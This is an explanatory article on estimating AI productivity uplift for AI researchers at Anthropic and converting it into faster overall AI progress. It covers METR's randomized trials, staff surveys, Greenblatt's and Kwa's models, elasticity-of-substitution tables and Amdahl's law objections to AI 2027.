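METR saw several reasons to doubt that the true figures were this high. Its own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. METR also examined the seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two value questions. It could see the results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Answers to the questions about months and about the fraction of value also differed noticeably, though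 they should have matched.

The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other respondents came from its staff's own networks. The answers are probably better evidence that speed and value differ than of how large each one is.

The distinction between task speedup and value uplift helps to interpret Anthropic's staff poll, which had a median of 4x. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking about how long their present tasks would take without AI. If so, their answers are closer to the speedup on new tasks than to value uplift. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and prioritize surveying managers or people who study productivity over the staff who do the work.

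### Randomized trials

A randomized trial compares tasks done with and without AI, so no one has to guess how long the work would have taken otherwise. In METR's first such trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). That is a task speedup of about 0.84x. The developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

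The slowdown is out of date, since it concerns the tools of early 2025 and developers with little experience of using them. The developers' mistaken beliefs are still relevant, because surveys depend on the same kind of judgement and the inequalities assume that people know where AI helps them.

The developers in the trial chose their tasks without knowing whether they could use AI, so METR thinks the mix was probably somewhere between the old tasks and the new ones. The trial therefore does not exactly measure the speedup on either. This made little difference in early 2025, when AI did not seem to change the developers' choice of tasks much, so the speedup and the increase in the value of their work were probably closer then than they are now.

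METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.22x, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, a speedup of about 1.04x, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect or slowed developers down.

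METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which are the ones where AI helps most. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

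Time had become harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI. Letting developers choose their own tasks had made the first trial realistic, but in the second it let them avoid the comparison between working with and without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, describes a pilot that removed this choice by giving everyone the same task: making a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants had eight hours of active working time and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

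Everyone in this comparison used AI, which probably makes it easier to find participants. But it means the 1.8x is the speedup from Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 already made people faster at this task, Fable 5's speedup over working without AI is larger than 1.8x. The task is closer to AI research than most of the open-source work in the earlier trials, but it is only one task, with a clear score. Because everyone had to do the same task, the result leaves out any gain from using a better model to do different work.

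## Speeding up researchers: faster staff, more staff or the same work without AI

Task speedup and value uplift describe a piece of work or one person's output. To assess a company's progress, one needs a figure for its research staff as a whole. One way to get it is to ask how much faster Anthropic's staff would have to work, or how many more people it would need, to be no worse off if it had to give up Claude.

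In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt set out four things that people might mean by "productivity uplift", in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from an AI safety research organisation:

- Serial labour acceleration. Suppose everyone at the company worked X times faster but had no AI, or only the AI of 2020. For what X would the company be indifferent between this and its present situation?
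- Parallel labour acceleration. Suppose the company had X times as many people, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company, but no AI. For what X would it be indifferent?
- Slowdown on current work. If the company had to do last week's work again without AI, how many times longer would it take?
- Share of work done by AI. What fraction of the work, such as lines of code, comes from AI?

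The trades concern only productivity, not safety. Staff with a serial labour acceleration of 4x get four hours of work done in every hour, at their usual quality and without burning out. They do everything faster, including meeting, reading and thinking. The company's chips run at the same speed as before, so a day-long training run still takes a day.

The answers can differ substantially. In the laboratory from the discussion of task speedup, where AI makes half of the work 5x faster, the serial labour acceleration is 2.24x, the same as the value uplift. The slowdown if the laboratory did its current work without AI is 3x, the same as the speedup on new tasks.

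Parallel labour acceleration depends on how much more work extra staff would get done. Suppose four times the staff would get as much done as the present staff at double speed. If AI makes the present staff 2.24 times as fast, the laboratory would need 2.24², or about 5, times as many people to match that speed without AI. Suppose also that AI types 90% of the code while the researchers instruct it and check the results. Somebody could call this a 10x acceleration because the researchers type only the remaining 10%.

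| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | 22.4 hours ÷ 10 hours | 2.24x |
| Slowdown on current work | 30 hours ÷ 10 hours | 3x |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 2.24² | 5x |
| Share of code written by AI | assumed | 90% (not 10x) |

### Ten times the staff or ten times the speed

Staff who work ten times faster could do the same work as a company with ten times the staff. Each person would do the work of ten colleagues, one after another, in the same amount of time, with much less need to explain things to other people.

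A company with more researchers can't easily match one with faster researchers, because many research steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A researcher whose training run keeps failing tries a fix, then uses the result to decide what to try next. Ten people can try ten fixes at once, but the result of the first might have shown that the other nine weren't worth trying.

Cotra describes a 10x serial acceleration as a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research as much by hiring more people, however many it hired. If that is right, no parallel multiplier, which counts the speedup as extra staff, can express the effect.

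The same help from AI should therefore produce a higher parallel number than serial number. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, it expected higher answers to its question about copies of oneself than to its question about months of work, because dividing work among people has costs. It did not clearly find this difference. Respondents may not have thought about how their copies would divide the work. If so, it is hard to distinguish faster staff from more staff using surveys, even where the difference is large.

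AI agents are more like extra workers than faster ones. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. People have to direct the agents and check their output, so the company does not gain the equivalent of seven times its staff. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents write.

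### When AI does 90% of the work

Suppose a project would take 100 hours without AI, and AI does the part that would have taken 90. If the staff could ignore that part, they would need 10 hours, and the acceleration would be 10x. If they spend 30 hours explaining what they want and checking the results, they need 40 hours in total, and the acceleration is 2.5x. Greenblatt notes that it is unclear how to divide the credit when people gather context so they can tell the AI what to do, and that it is hard to convert a share of lines into any kind of acceleration.

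The share also depends on which code one counts. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but the company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more for a wider category that includes scripts and experimental code. Dividing 1 by the remaining share would give 5x for 80% and 10x for 90%.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI that reduced that time to zero would only double their speed on the same work. Under Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. If that 60% had taken them no time at all, they would have been 2.5x as fast.

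The slowdown on current work can be even more misleading. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. By that estimate, one engineer's month of work would have taken 48 times as long without AI. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not have happened without AI, because the company would have put up with the errors instead.

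### Anthropic's 4x

Greenblatt's post was a response to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had surveyed technical staff about the productivity uplift they got from the model "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (A geometric mean gives less weight to a few very high answers than an ordinary average does.) Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience, but that uplift on individual tasks does not translate one-for-one into faster research.

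Greenblatt objected that outsiders could not tell what the 4x meant or how firmly Anthropic believed it, although it was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model sped up research. Anthropic later said it had polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, on Slack according to METR. The median answer was also about 4x, for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic added that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or possible biases.

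The same answer can mean quite different things. Suppose the staff of the example laboratory had answered 4x, and that the answer was correct. How much AI speeds up their coding, and how much it is worth to them, would depend on what they had in mind:

| What the 4x measures | Speedup of coding | Serial labour acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster they would have to work without AI | 16x | 4x |
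| How much longer their present work would take without AI | 7x | 2.65x |
| How many times more staff would make up for losing AI | 4x | 2x |
| How much faster they do the tasks that AI is good at | 4x | 2x |

Anthropic's phrase about projects that people would have worked on regardless suggests that the 4x could also be the speedup on old tasks. That would be very impressive, because AI would have to take over at least three quarters of the old work, even if that part then took no time. But people can add extra checks and dashboards to the same project, so the phrase does not exclude low-value work.

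The reading about tasks that AI is good at also seems possible. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of Anthropic staff say a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Because the question covers only such tasks, a 4x answer is weak evidence about the speedup over a whole day.

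Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the serial labour acceleration was 4x. His own guess was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and he had low confidence in both figures. He also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If it had really been 4x, his median forecast for the automation of coding would have dropped from four years away to about 1.3 years, mainly because AI would already have been much more capable than he had thought.

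Another survey in the system card partly supports his doubts. Of 18 participants, only one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. They said its weaknesses included managing week-long, ambiguous tasks and checking its own work. Serial labour acceleration could still be high, since a tool can help people a great deal without being able to replace any of them.

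METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already criticised a similar survey about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Anthropic also labelled the main table as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see". It asked only the five people who gave higher answers to clarify what they meant. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

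These flaws would tend to make AI look less capable than it is. METR has the opposite concern about productivity questions, because it expects people to overstate their gains. The sample of 16 was also a problem for those questions. The same employees estimated their productivity gains from Opus 4.6 at between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%. Without a single answer of 700%, the mean would fall to about 115%.

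The Mythos Preview poll had far more respondents, but a bigger sample does not help if respondents interpret the question in different ways. This may be why Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they do not represent all staff.

### The later figure of 12x

According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from internal models by November 2026. Cotra worked backwards from the speedup in the company's overall progress to estimate that AI was making researchers roughly 10x as fast, and found the two figures surprisingly close.

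The agreement is suggestive, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 10x is a serial labour acceleration that rests on several uncertain assumptions, and Cotra considers much higher or lower values plausible. If the staff were thinking about how long their present work would take without AI, 12x would correspond to a serial labour acceleration of only 4.8x in the example laboratory.

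The increase since March has the same problem. On that reading, when people's answers rise from 4x to 12x, serial labour acceleration rises only from 2.65x to 4.8x, a factor of 1.8 instead of 3. People do more low-value work as AI makes it easier, so their answers can grow faster than the value of their work.

### From 8x the code to 2.83x the research

Kwa starts from the 8x rise in code merged per contributor, which Anthropic can count, instead of relying on self-reports. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, while Kwa uses 2021–2024. Using 2024 or 2021–2024 makes little difference because output per person was flat in those years. Including 2025, when output had begun to rise, would raise the baseline and lower the multiple.

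The 8x is also an average over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it may not describe the median contributor.

To get from code to research, Kwa uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

value = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With s = ½, this is the square-root formula of the example laboratory. The derivation has three steps:

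1. In this model, people who divide their time well go on spending the same share of it on coding, however fast coding becomes.
2. Kwa assumes that AI does not help with anything else, so the amount of other work stays the same.
3. If code rises by a factor of 8, value therefore rises by a factor of 8^s. With half the time spent on coding, that is √8 ≈ 2.83.

Kwa interprets the 2.83x as a serial labour acceleration.

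The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution, ε, is exactly 1. Kwa's general model allows any elasticity and leads to the same formula for value uplift, here called U, as in the discussion of task speedup. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, the speedup of coding, but the amount of code gives a second equation. Code output is speed multiplied by time, so the factor M by which it has grown is

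M = g × (share of time on coding with AI ÷ share without AI) = g^ε ÷ U^(ε−1)

With M = 8 and s = ½, each elasticity allows only one speedup of coding and therefore only one value uplift. Applied to a ten-hour day, Kwa's results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup of coding | Hours of coding per day with AI | Value uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 0.35 | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 1.7 | 2.75x |
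| 1 | 8x | 5 | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 8.3 | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 9.5 | 3.07x |

In every row, the researcher writes the same amount of code, 8x what they used to write in five hours. Researchers gain at low elasticities because an enormous speedup of coding leaves them much more time for everything else, and at high elasticities because they can do more of the work that AI speeds up.

Kwa also shows why these effects almost cancel out. Near an elasticity of 1,

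change in ln U ≈ s(1 − s) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (ε − 1)

The bracket includes (ln M)² ÷ 2 because a given speedup is worth more to people who can easily shift towards coding. It includes −ln M because, if they do shift, a smaller speedup is enough to account for the same amount of code. The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, which means 7.4x as much code, and 8x happens to be close to that.

So this is a coincidence. If Anthropic had produced 30x as much code, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give results from 3.5x to 8.5x.

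The result is much more sensitive to the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If that share is 70%, the Cobb-Douglas model gives 4.3x, and if it is one third, the model gives exactly 2x. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

The amount of code also sets a lower limit on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0, researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions, so they could at most double their output of code. At 0.3, they would now be coding for about 20 minutes a day, which Kwa finds implausible. He concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, assuming people divide their time sensibly.

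### How much of the code counts

Anthropic itself says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In the Cobb-Douglas model that assumes half the time is spent on coding, the uplift drops to 2x if only half the code counts.

Kwa first considers that AI may help less with important code than with routine code, and assumes that the speedup on important code is the cube root of the speedup on routine code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, 8x as much code implies speedups of about 23x on routine code and 2.8x on important code, and value rises 2.49x. Other plausible splits give between 2.33x and 2.66x.

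This could be lower still, since AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes with AI had between 1.22x and 2.57x as many lines. Adjusting for Kwa's central estimate of 1.83x, which he calls sketchy, would reduce the 8x to about 4.4x and the uplift to roughly 2x.

He doubts that verbosity explains more than about a factor of 2, because much of the increase came after the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code. Output per person was 2.5x the baseline that quarter and later rose to 5.8x and then 8x, although the newer models did not seem much wordier. Dismissing the whole 2.5x as padding would still leave a 3.2x rise, and √3.2 is about 1.8. But verbosity could still have grown if researchers no longer had time to read what AI wrote.

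Some code may work but be of little use to research, such as code from the Cadillac tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. Kwa estimates a minimum value for this code. Someone who spends an hour on a task that AI makes 25x faster could have spent that hour writing ordinary code by hand, so the result must be worth at least an hour of ordinary work. That is 4% of the 25 hours the task would have taken without AI, a minimum low enough that much of the code could still be nearly worthless.

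It also assumes that people use their time well. Kwa accepts that they may not, since coding with AI can be more fun than the alternatives, and he expects this problem to grow as AI improves because people can produce more useless code in the same time. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one obvious reason to write too many.

He considers two other explanations unlikely. One is that AI enormously speeds up the writing of a small amount of unimportant code and helps with nothing else. But people now write so little code by hand that AI must be helping with important code too. The other is a change in who counts as a contributor. If sales staff have started to code, for example, they would lower the average unless they wrote more than the average engineer.

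The 2.83x figure could also be too low. If AI made the other half of the work just 1.3x faster, the uplift would be 3.22x.

Kwa still settles on about 2.5x. His colleague Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agreed that 2x was plausible for a single researcher but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush thought no single metric could show what is happening in the early days of AI improving itself. He was also less sure than Kwa that it hardly matters which people the average includes.

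Rush mainly disagreed with Kwa about the size of the discounts. If AI code is 1.5x as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x than to 8x. In Kwa's model, that would make researchers only about 1.6x as productive, which is very close to Greenblatt's guess from April. Rush's discounts are no better established than Kwa's, but they are not extreme, and together they bring the result below 2x. Anthropic could narrow the gap between the two estimates by using its internal data to check how much of the new code is padding and how much researchers would miss.

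## From faster researchers to faster progress: why the multiplier shrinks

Estimates of how much AI sped up Anthropic's researchers in the first half of 2026 range from about 1.5x to 4x. Whichever is right, the company's progress sped up by less, because progress also depends on chips for experiments and larger training runs.

In an appendix to an April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt converts a speedup in staff work into a speedup in progress in two steps. The first accounts for experiment compute and the second for training compute.

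### From labour to overall progress

Suppose everyone at a company works X times faster and the company also has X times as much experiment compute. Algorithmic progress should then go X times faster, because the same work takes 1/X of the time. (This treats more chips as equivalent to faster chips, which Greenblatt thinks makes little difference.) If only the staff speed up, the gain is smaller. Greenblatt's formula is

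speedup of algorithmic progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is the serial labour acceleration, or how much faster staff would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. C is the factor by which experiment compute grows. The exponents sum to 1, so that X times the labour speed and X times the compute give X times the progress. The exponent of 0.55 on L reflects a judgement that labour matters slightly more than compute.

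If the company has the same chips with and without AI, C is 1 and only L^0.55 remains. If AI makes staff 4x as fast, algorithmic progress is about 2.15x as fast. Diminishing returns cancel out, as they do in AI 2027's definition.

For the second step, Greenblatt assumes that algorithms supply two thirds of overall progress and larger training runs the other third. Only the first part speeds up:

overall multiplier = 2/3 × speedup of algorithmic progress + 1/3

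With 4x labour, this comes to about 1.75x.

In the example laboratory, AI makes coding 5x faster and researchers 2.24x as fast. Suppose that without AI, the laboratory's effective compute would double three times a year, twice from better algorithms and once from larger training runs. With AI, algorithmic progress is 2.24^0.55 ≈ 1.56x as fast, so better algorithms produce 3.11 doublings a year, while larger training runs still produce one. The total is 4.11 doublings instead of 3, so overall progress is 1.37x as fast.

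| Serial labour acceleration | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic) | 1.27x | 1.18x |
| 2.24x (the example laboratory) | 1.56x | 1.37x |
| 2.5x (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66x | 1.44x |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff poll, taken literally) | 2.15x | 1.75x |

So 5x, 2.24x, 1.56x and 1.37x can all describe the same AI in the same laboratory.

### How much depends on the constants

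Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.7 or 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible too. The difference is large:

| Labour exponent | Overall progress, example laboratory | Overall progress at 4x labour | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.37x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 1.50x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

The last column gives the L needed to double overall progress. Algorithmic progress would have to go 2.5x as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2, so with an exponent of 0.55, L must be 2.5^(1/0.55) ≈ 5.3. If Anthropic's staff really were 4x as fast, the company would already have doubled its overall progress under one of these exponents but would be far short of that under another.

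We can use spending to roughly check the labour exponent. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget as well as possible, the percentage gain in research from 1% more of an input is proportional to that input's share of spending. Otherwise the company could get more research for the same money by shifting spending between inputs. They cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which seems to suggest a labour exponent of about a third.

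But a larger payroll adds staff rather than making them faster. In the example laboratory, quadrupling the staff gets only as much done as doubling the speed of the present staff, so 1% more staff is worth about 0.5% more speed. If the exponent on speed is 0.5, then 1% more staff adds 0.25% to the rate of progress and 1% more compute adds 0.5%. That two-to-one ratio matches spending two thirds on compute and one third on staff, so the same estimate can support an exponent close to Greenblatt's. This check is weak because it depends on an assumption about extra staff, and because companies may not know what they would gain from each input.

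The two-thirds share of overall progress attributed to algorithms in the second step is also uncertain. Among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, software progress across the whole development process is 3.5x or 10x a year, while training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010. The 10x is the rough central guess in the newsletter post from Epoch AI. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, algorithms would supply about 45% of overall progress at the lower software rate and 60% at the higher, and 4x labour would speed up overall progress by about 1.5x or 1.7x, respectively. A share of two thirds would require software progress of about 20x a year.

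The overall multiplier also depends on when the share is measured. Greenblatt's formula uses the share of progress that would come from algorithms without AI. If two thirds is their share today, after AI has sped them up, then removing AI shrinks that two thirds and leaves the other third unchanged. With 4x labour, the overall multiplier is then 1 ÷ (2/3 ÷ 2.15 + 1/3), or about 1.55x instead of 1.75x.

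Both versions treat algorithms and training runs as independent sources of progress, although some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute keeps up. A lab that found such improvements faster than it bought chips would have to wait to benefit from them, so its overall multiplier would be lower than the formula suggests.

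### How much labour it takes to double progress

Anthropic's safety rules attach consequences to a doubling of overall progress, so it matters how fast its researchers would have to become to cause one. Published answers differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Source | Serial labour acceleration needed | What doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5x | Algorithmic progress |
| Greenblatt | 5.3x | Overall progress |
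| AI Futures model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8x | Overall progress |
| Anthropic | ten times the uplift it observed (40x if that was 4x) | Overall progress |

The first two differ only in definition. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponent to solve L^0.55 = 2, which gives 3.5x, but leaves out the second step, which converts algorithmic progress to overall progress. He then compares the result with Anthropic's threshold, which concerns overall progress. On Greenblatt's assumptions, the right figure for that comparison is 5.3x. The same step also changes Kwa's estimate of where Anthropic stood. His 2.83x for researchers becomes 1.77x in algorithmic progress, which seems close to the threshold, but only 1.51x in overall progress.

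Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project disagree about the facts, though perhaps not by much. Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of their model with somewhat different constants. A modest change to either of two constants would raise his requirement from 5.3x to around 8x. It would be 7.4x if algorithms supplied half of overall progress, as AI 2027 assumed, or 8x if they supplied two thirds but the labour exponent were 0.44.

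Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that doubling overall progress in this way would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift was a 4x serial labour acceleration, doubling progress would take 40x. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this, and under his formula 40x labour gives 5.4x overall progress. For 40x to give only 2x, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25, which is below even his low alternative.

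Much of this gap could still come from definitions. If the survey answers describe how much longer people's present work would take without AI, a serial labour acceleration of 5.3x in the example laboratory corresponds to an answer of about 14.5x, which is still well below 40x. Alternatively, if the true acceleration was Greenblatt's 1.55x and Anthropic meant ten times that, the requirement would be 15.5x, which fits a labour exponent of one third.

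Anthropic had not published the model behind its claim, so outsiders could not tell which of these it meant. Greenblatt asked the company to write the model up, even informally, or to have a third party review it. This seems reasonable, since the choice between 5x and 40x could determine how long the company waits before it considers the threshold close.

### When faster staff cannot make up for scarce chips

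Greenblatt's formula has no upper limit. It implies that if staff became a million times faster, algorithmic progress would be almost 2,000 times faster on the same chips. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30x, and considers an alternative in which labour and compute replace each other less easily.

That alternative is a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With the same weights and no extra compute, it is

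speedup of algorithmic progress = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/ε

The elasticity of substitution, ε, now measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute. At ε = 1, the function becomes L^0.55. Below 1, scarce chips eventually set a ceiling:

| Elasticity of substitution | Algorithmic progress at 2.24x labour | At 4x labour | With unlimited labour | Labour needed to double overall progress |
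|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26x | 1.3x | 1.3x | impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.44x | 1.7x | 2.2x | impossible |
| 0.8 | 1.53x | 2.0x | 24x | 6.4x |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 1.56x | 2.1x | no limit | 5.3x |
| 2 | 1.62x | 2.4x | no limit | 4.2x |

For the example laboratory, any elasticity from 0.5 to 2 gives roughly the same answer. The elasticity matters much more for large speedups. Below about 0.53, no increase in staff speed could double overall progress without more chips.

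Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to infer it from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, with inconclusive results. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether larger training runs also require larger experiments. If they do, a company that doubles its chips may not be able to run any more useful experiments than before. (Kwa's lower limit of 0.5 doesn't help, because it concerns how easily coding replaces researchers' other work.)

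The best evidence would come from giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking managers by what factor their progress would increase with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Under a Cobb-Douglas function such as Greenblatt's, the third answer should equal the first two multiplied together. If it is larger, researchers and compute are poor substitutes for each other.

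They are also sceptical of choosing any particular function to describe how people, AI systems and chips combine. The right function depends on how much extra intelligence helps research, which researchers understand poorly. They think it may be possible to measure directly how much research effort rises when AI improves, without knowing the whole function.

Greenblatt leans towards the Cobb-Douglas form. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, further gains in coding matter less and less as the company runs short of experiment compute. The two views imply similar multipliers for 2026 but could lead to very different forecasts of what happens once AI does most of the research.

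### Amdahl's law

AI 2027's forecasters allowed for such bottlenecks when they estimated that roughly 100x faster coding would make algorithmic progress only about 5x faster. Amdahl's law suggests that even 5x may be too much. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

times faster. When coding takes up half of researchers' time, making it 100x faster speeds up their old work by only 1.98x. To get 5x in this way, coding would have to take up about 81% of the whole research process, including the wait for experiments.

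Under Amdahl's law, AI 2027's later multipliers of 250x and 2,000x are even harder to reach, because at most 0.4% and 0.05% of the work could continue at human speed. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an online response to the scenario, argues that AI research involves too many kinds of work for so little of it to stay at that speed. Besides running experiments, people collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety. Fields such as law or business planning may each need their own experts to produce training data and judge results.

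In the discussion below the post, its author gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI hardly helps with ten of them, those ten make up at least 1% of the work and limit the speedup to 100x, however good AI becomes at the other 190.

A similar limit can apply to the model that researchers are trying to improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, where AI helps to reduce the compute needed for only one. If both parts start out needing the same amount of compute, reducing one part's compute by a factor of 10 cuts the total by 45%, and reducing it by a factor of 100 cuts the total by 49.5%. Progress would be fast at first and then stall until AI could help with the other part as well. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, since AI is probably most useful where results are easy to check.

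### Replies to the objection

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. Researchers with 100x faster coding would code more and use code to save time on other work. In the example laboratory's value formula, 100x faster coding makes researchers √100 = 10x as fast, rather than the 1.98x given by Amdahl's law. Algorithmic progress is then 3.5x as fast with Greenblatt's exponent, or 5x as fast with an exponent of 0.7.

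AI 2027's figure is therefore possible, but only under fairly generous assumptions. If code replaced other work less easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same 100x increase would make researchers 3.3x as fast and algorithmic progress 1.9x as fast.

The law also matters much less once AI can do every part of the job, because no part of the research then has to go on at human speed. Greenblatt pointed out in the same discussion that AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher can do every part. If AI is no better than people at the ten difficult activities but does them 30x faster, the limit in the example rises from 100x to 3,000x.

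Greenblatt compared this with pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no experiments. A billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, working 1,000x faster, would surely speed up the field by more than 1,000x, however many kinds of task it involves. An argument against very large multipliers in AI research therefore has to depend on the limited supply of chips for experiments.

The post's author accepted that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of AI 2027's milestones. The remaining disagreement was about how long it would take to get from superhuman coding to superhuman research, and how much AI would help on the way. The objection is still a good one for 2026, when AI did some parts of the work far better than others.

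A separate report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that full automation would make software progress 2x to 32x as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8x. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress 8x as fast would require labour 44x as fast, which is beyond the range in which he trusts the formula.

### Getting more from the same chips

AI could also make each experiment more useful. AI 2027's forecasters imagined an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. They argued that much better choices could more than double the rate of progress, even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* objects that good judgement about experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it can run them.

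Recent evidence suggests that part of this skill has arrived sooner. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. They designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

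Because this result is a multiplier on experiment compute, it enters Greenblatt's formula as a change in C. If AI chose all the example laboratory's experiments and achieved the same saving, algorithmic progress would rise by another factor of 2.3^0.45 ≈ 1.45, from 1.56x to 2.26x, and overall progress would reach 1.84x.

One could also express the whole effect as a serial labour acceleration, which would rise from 2.24x to 4.4x. Multiplying that by 1.45x would count the same gain twice, because serial labour acceleration already covers everything AI does for the company. Anyone who combines a staff survey with a separate estimate of AI's research judgement could easily make this mistake.

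The saving in a real laboratory would probably be smaller. The test problems came with a clear score and fitted on one chip, and the participants did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from two earlier models, whose multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Among 540 submissions by AI models, they found none with a truly new idea. (They found none among the human submissions either.)

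Companies can also change their research to get more from a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists several ways plentiful AI labour could help. AI could find bugs before an experiment starts, study each result in more depth and stop experiments as soon as the answer is clear. It could replace large experiments with small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Companies could do more work on prompts and the software around models, which needs little compute. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

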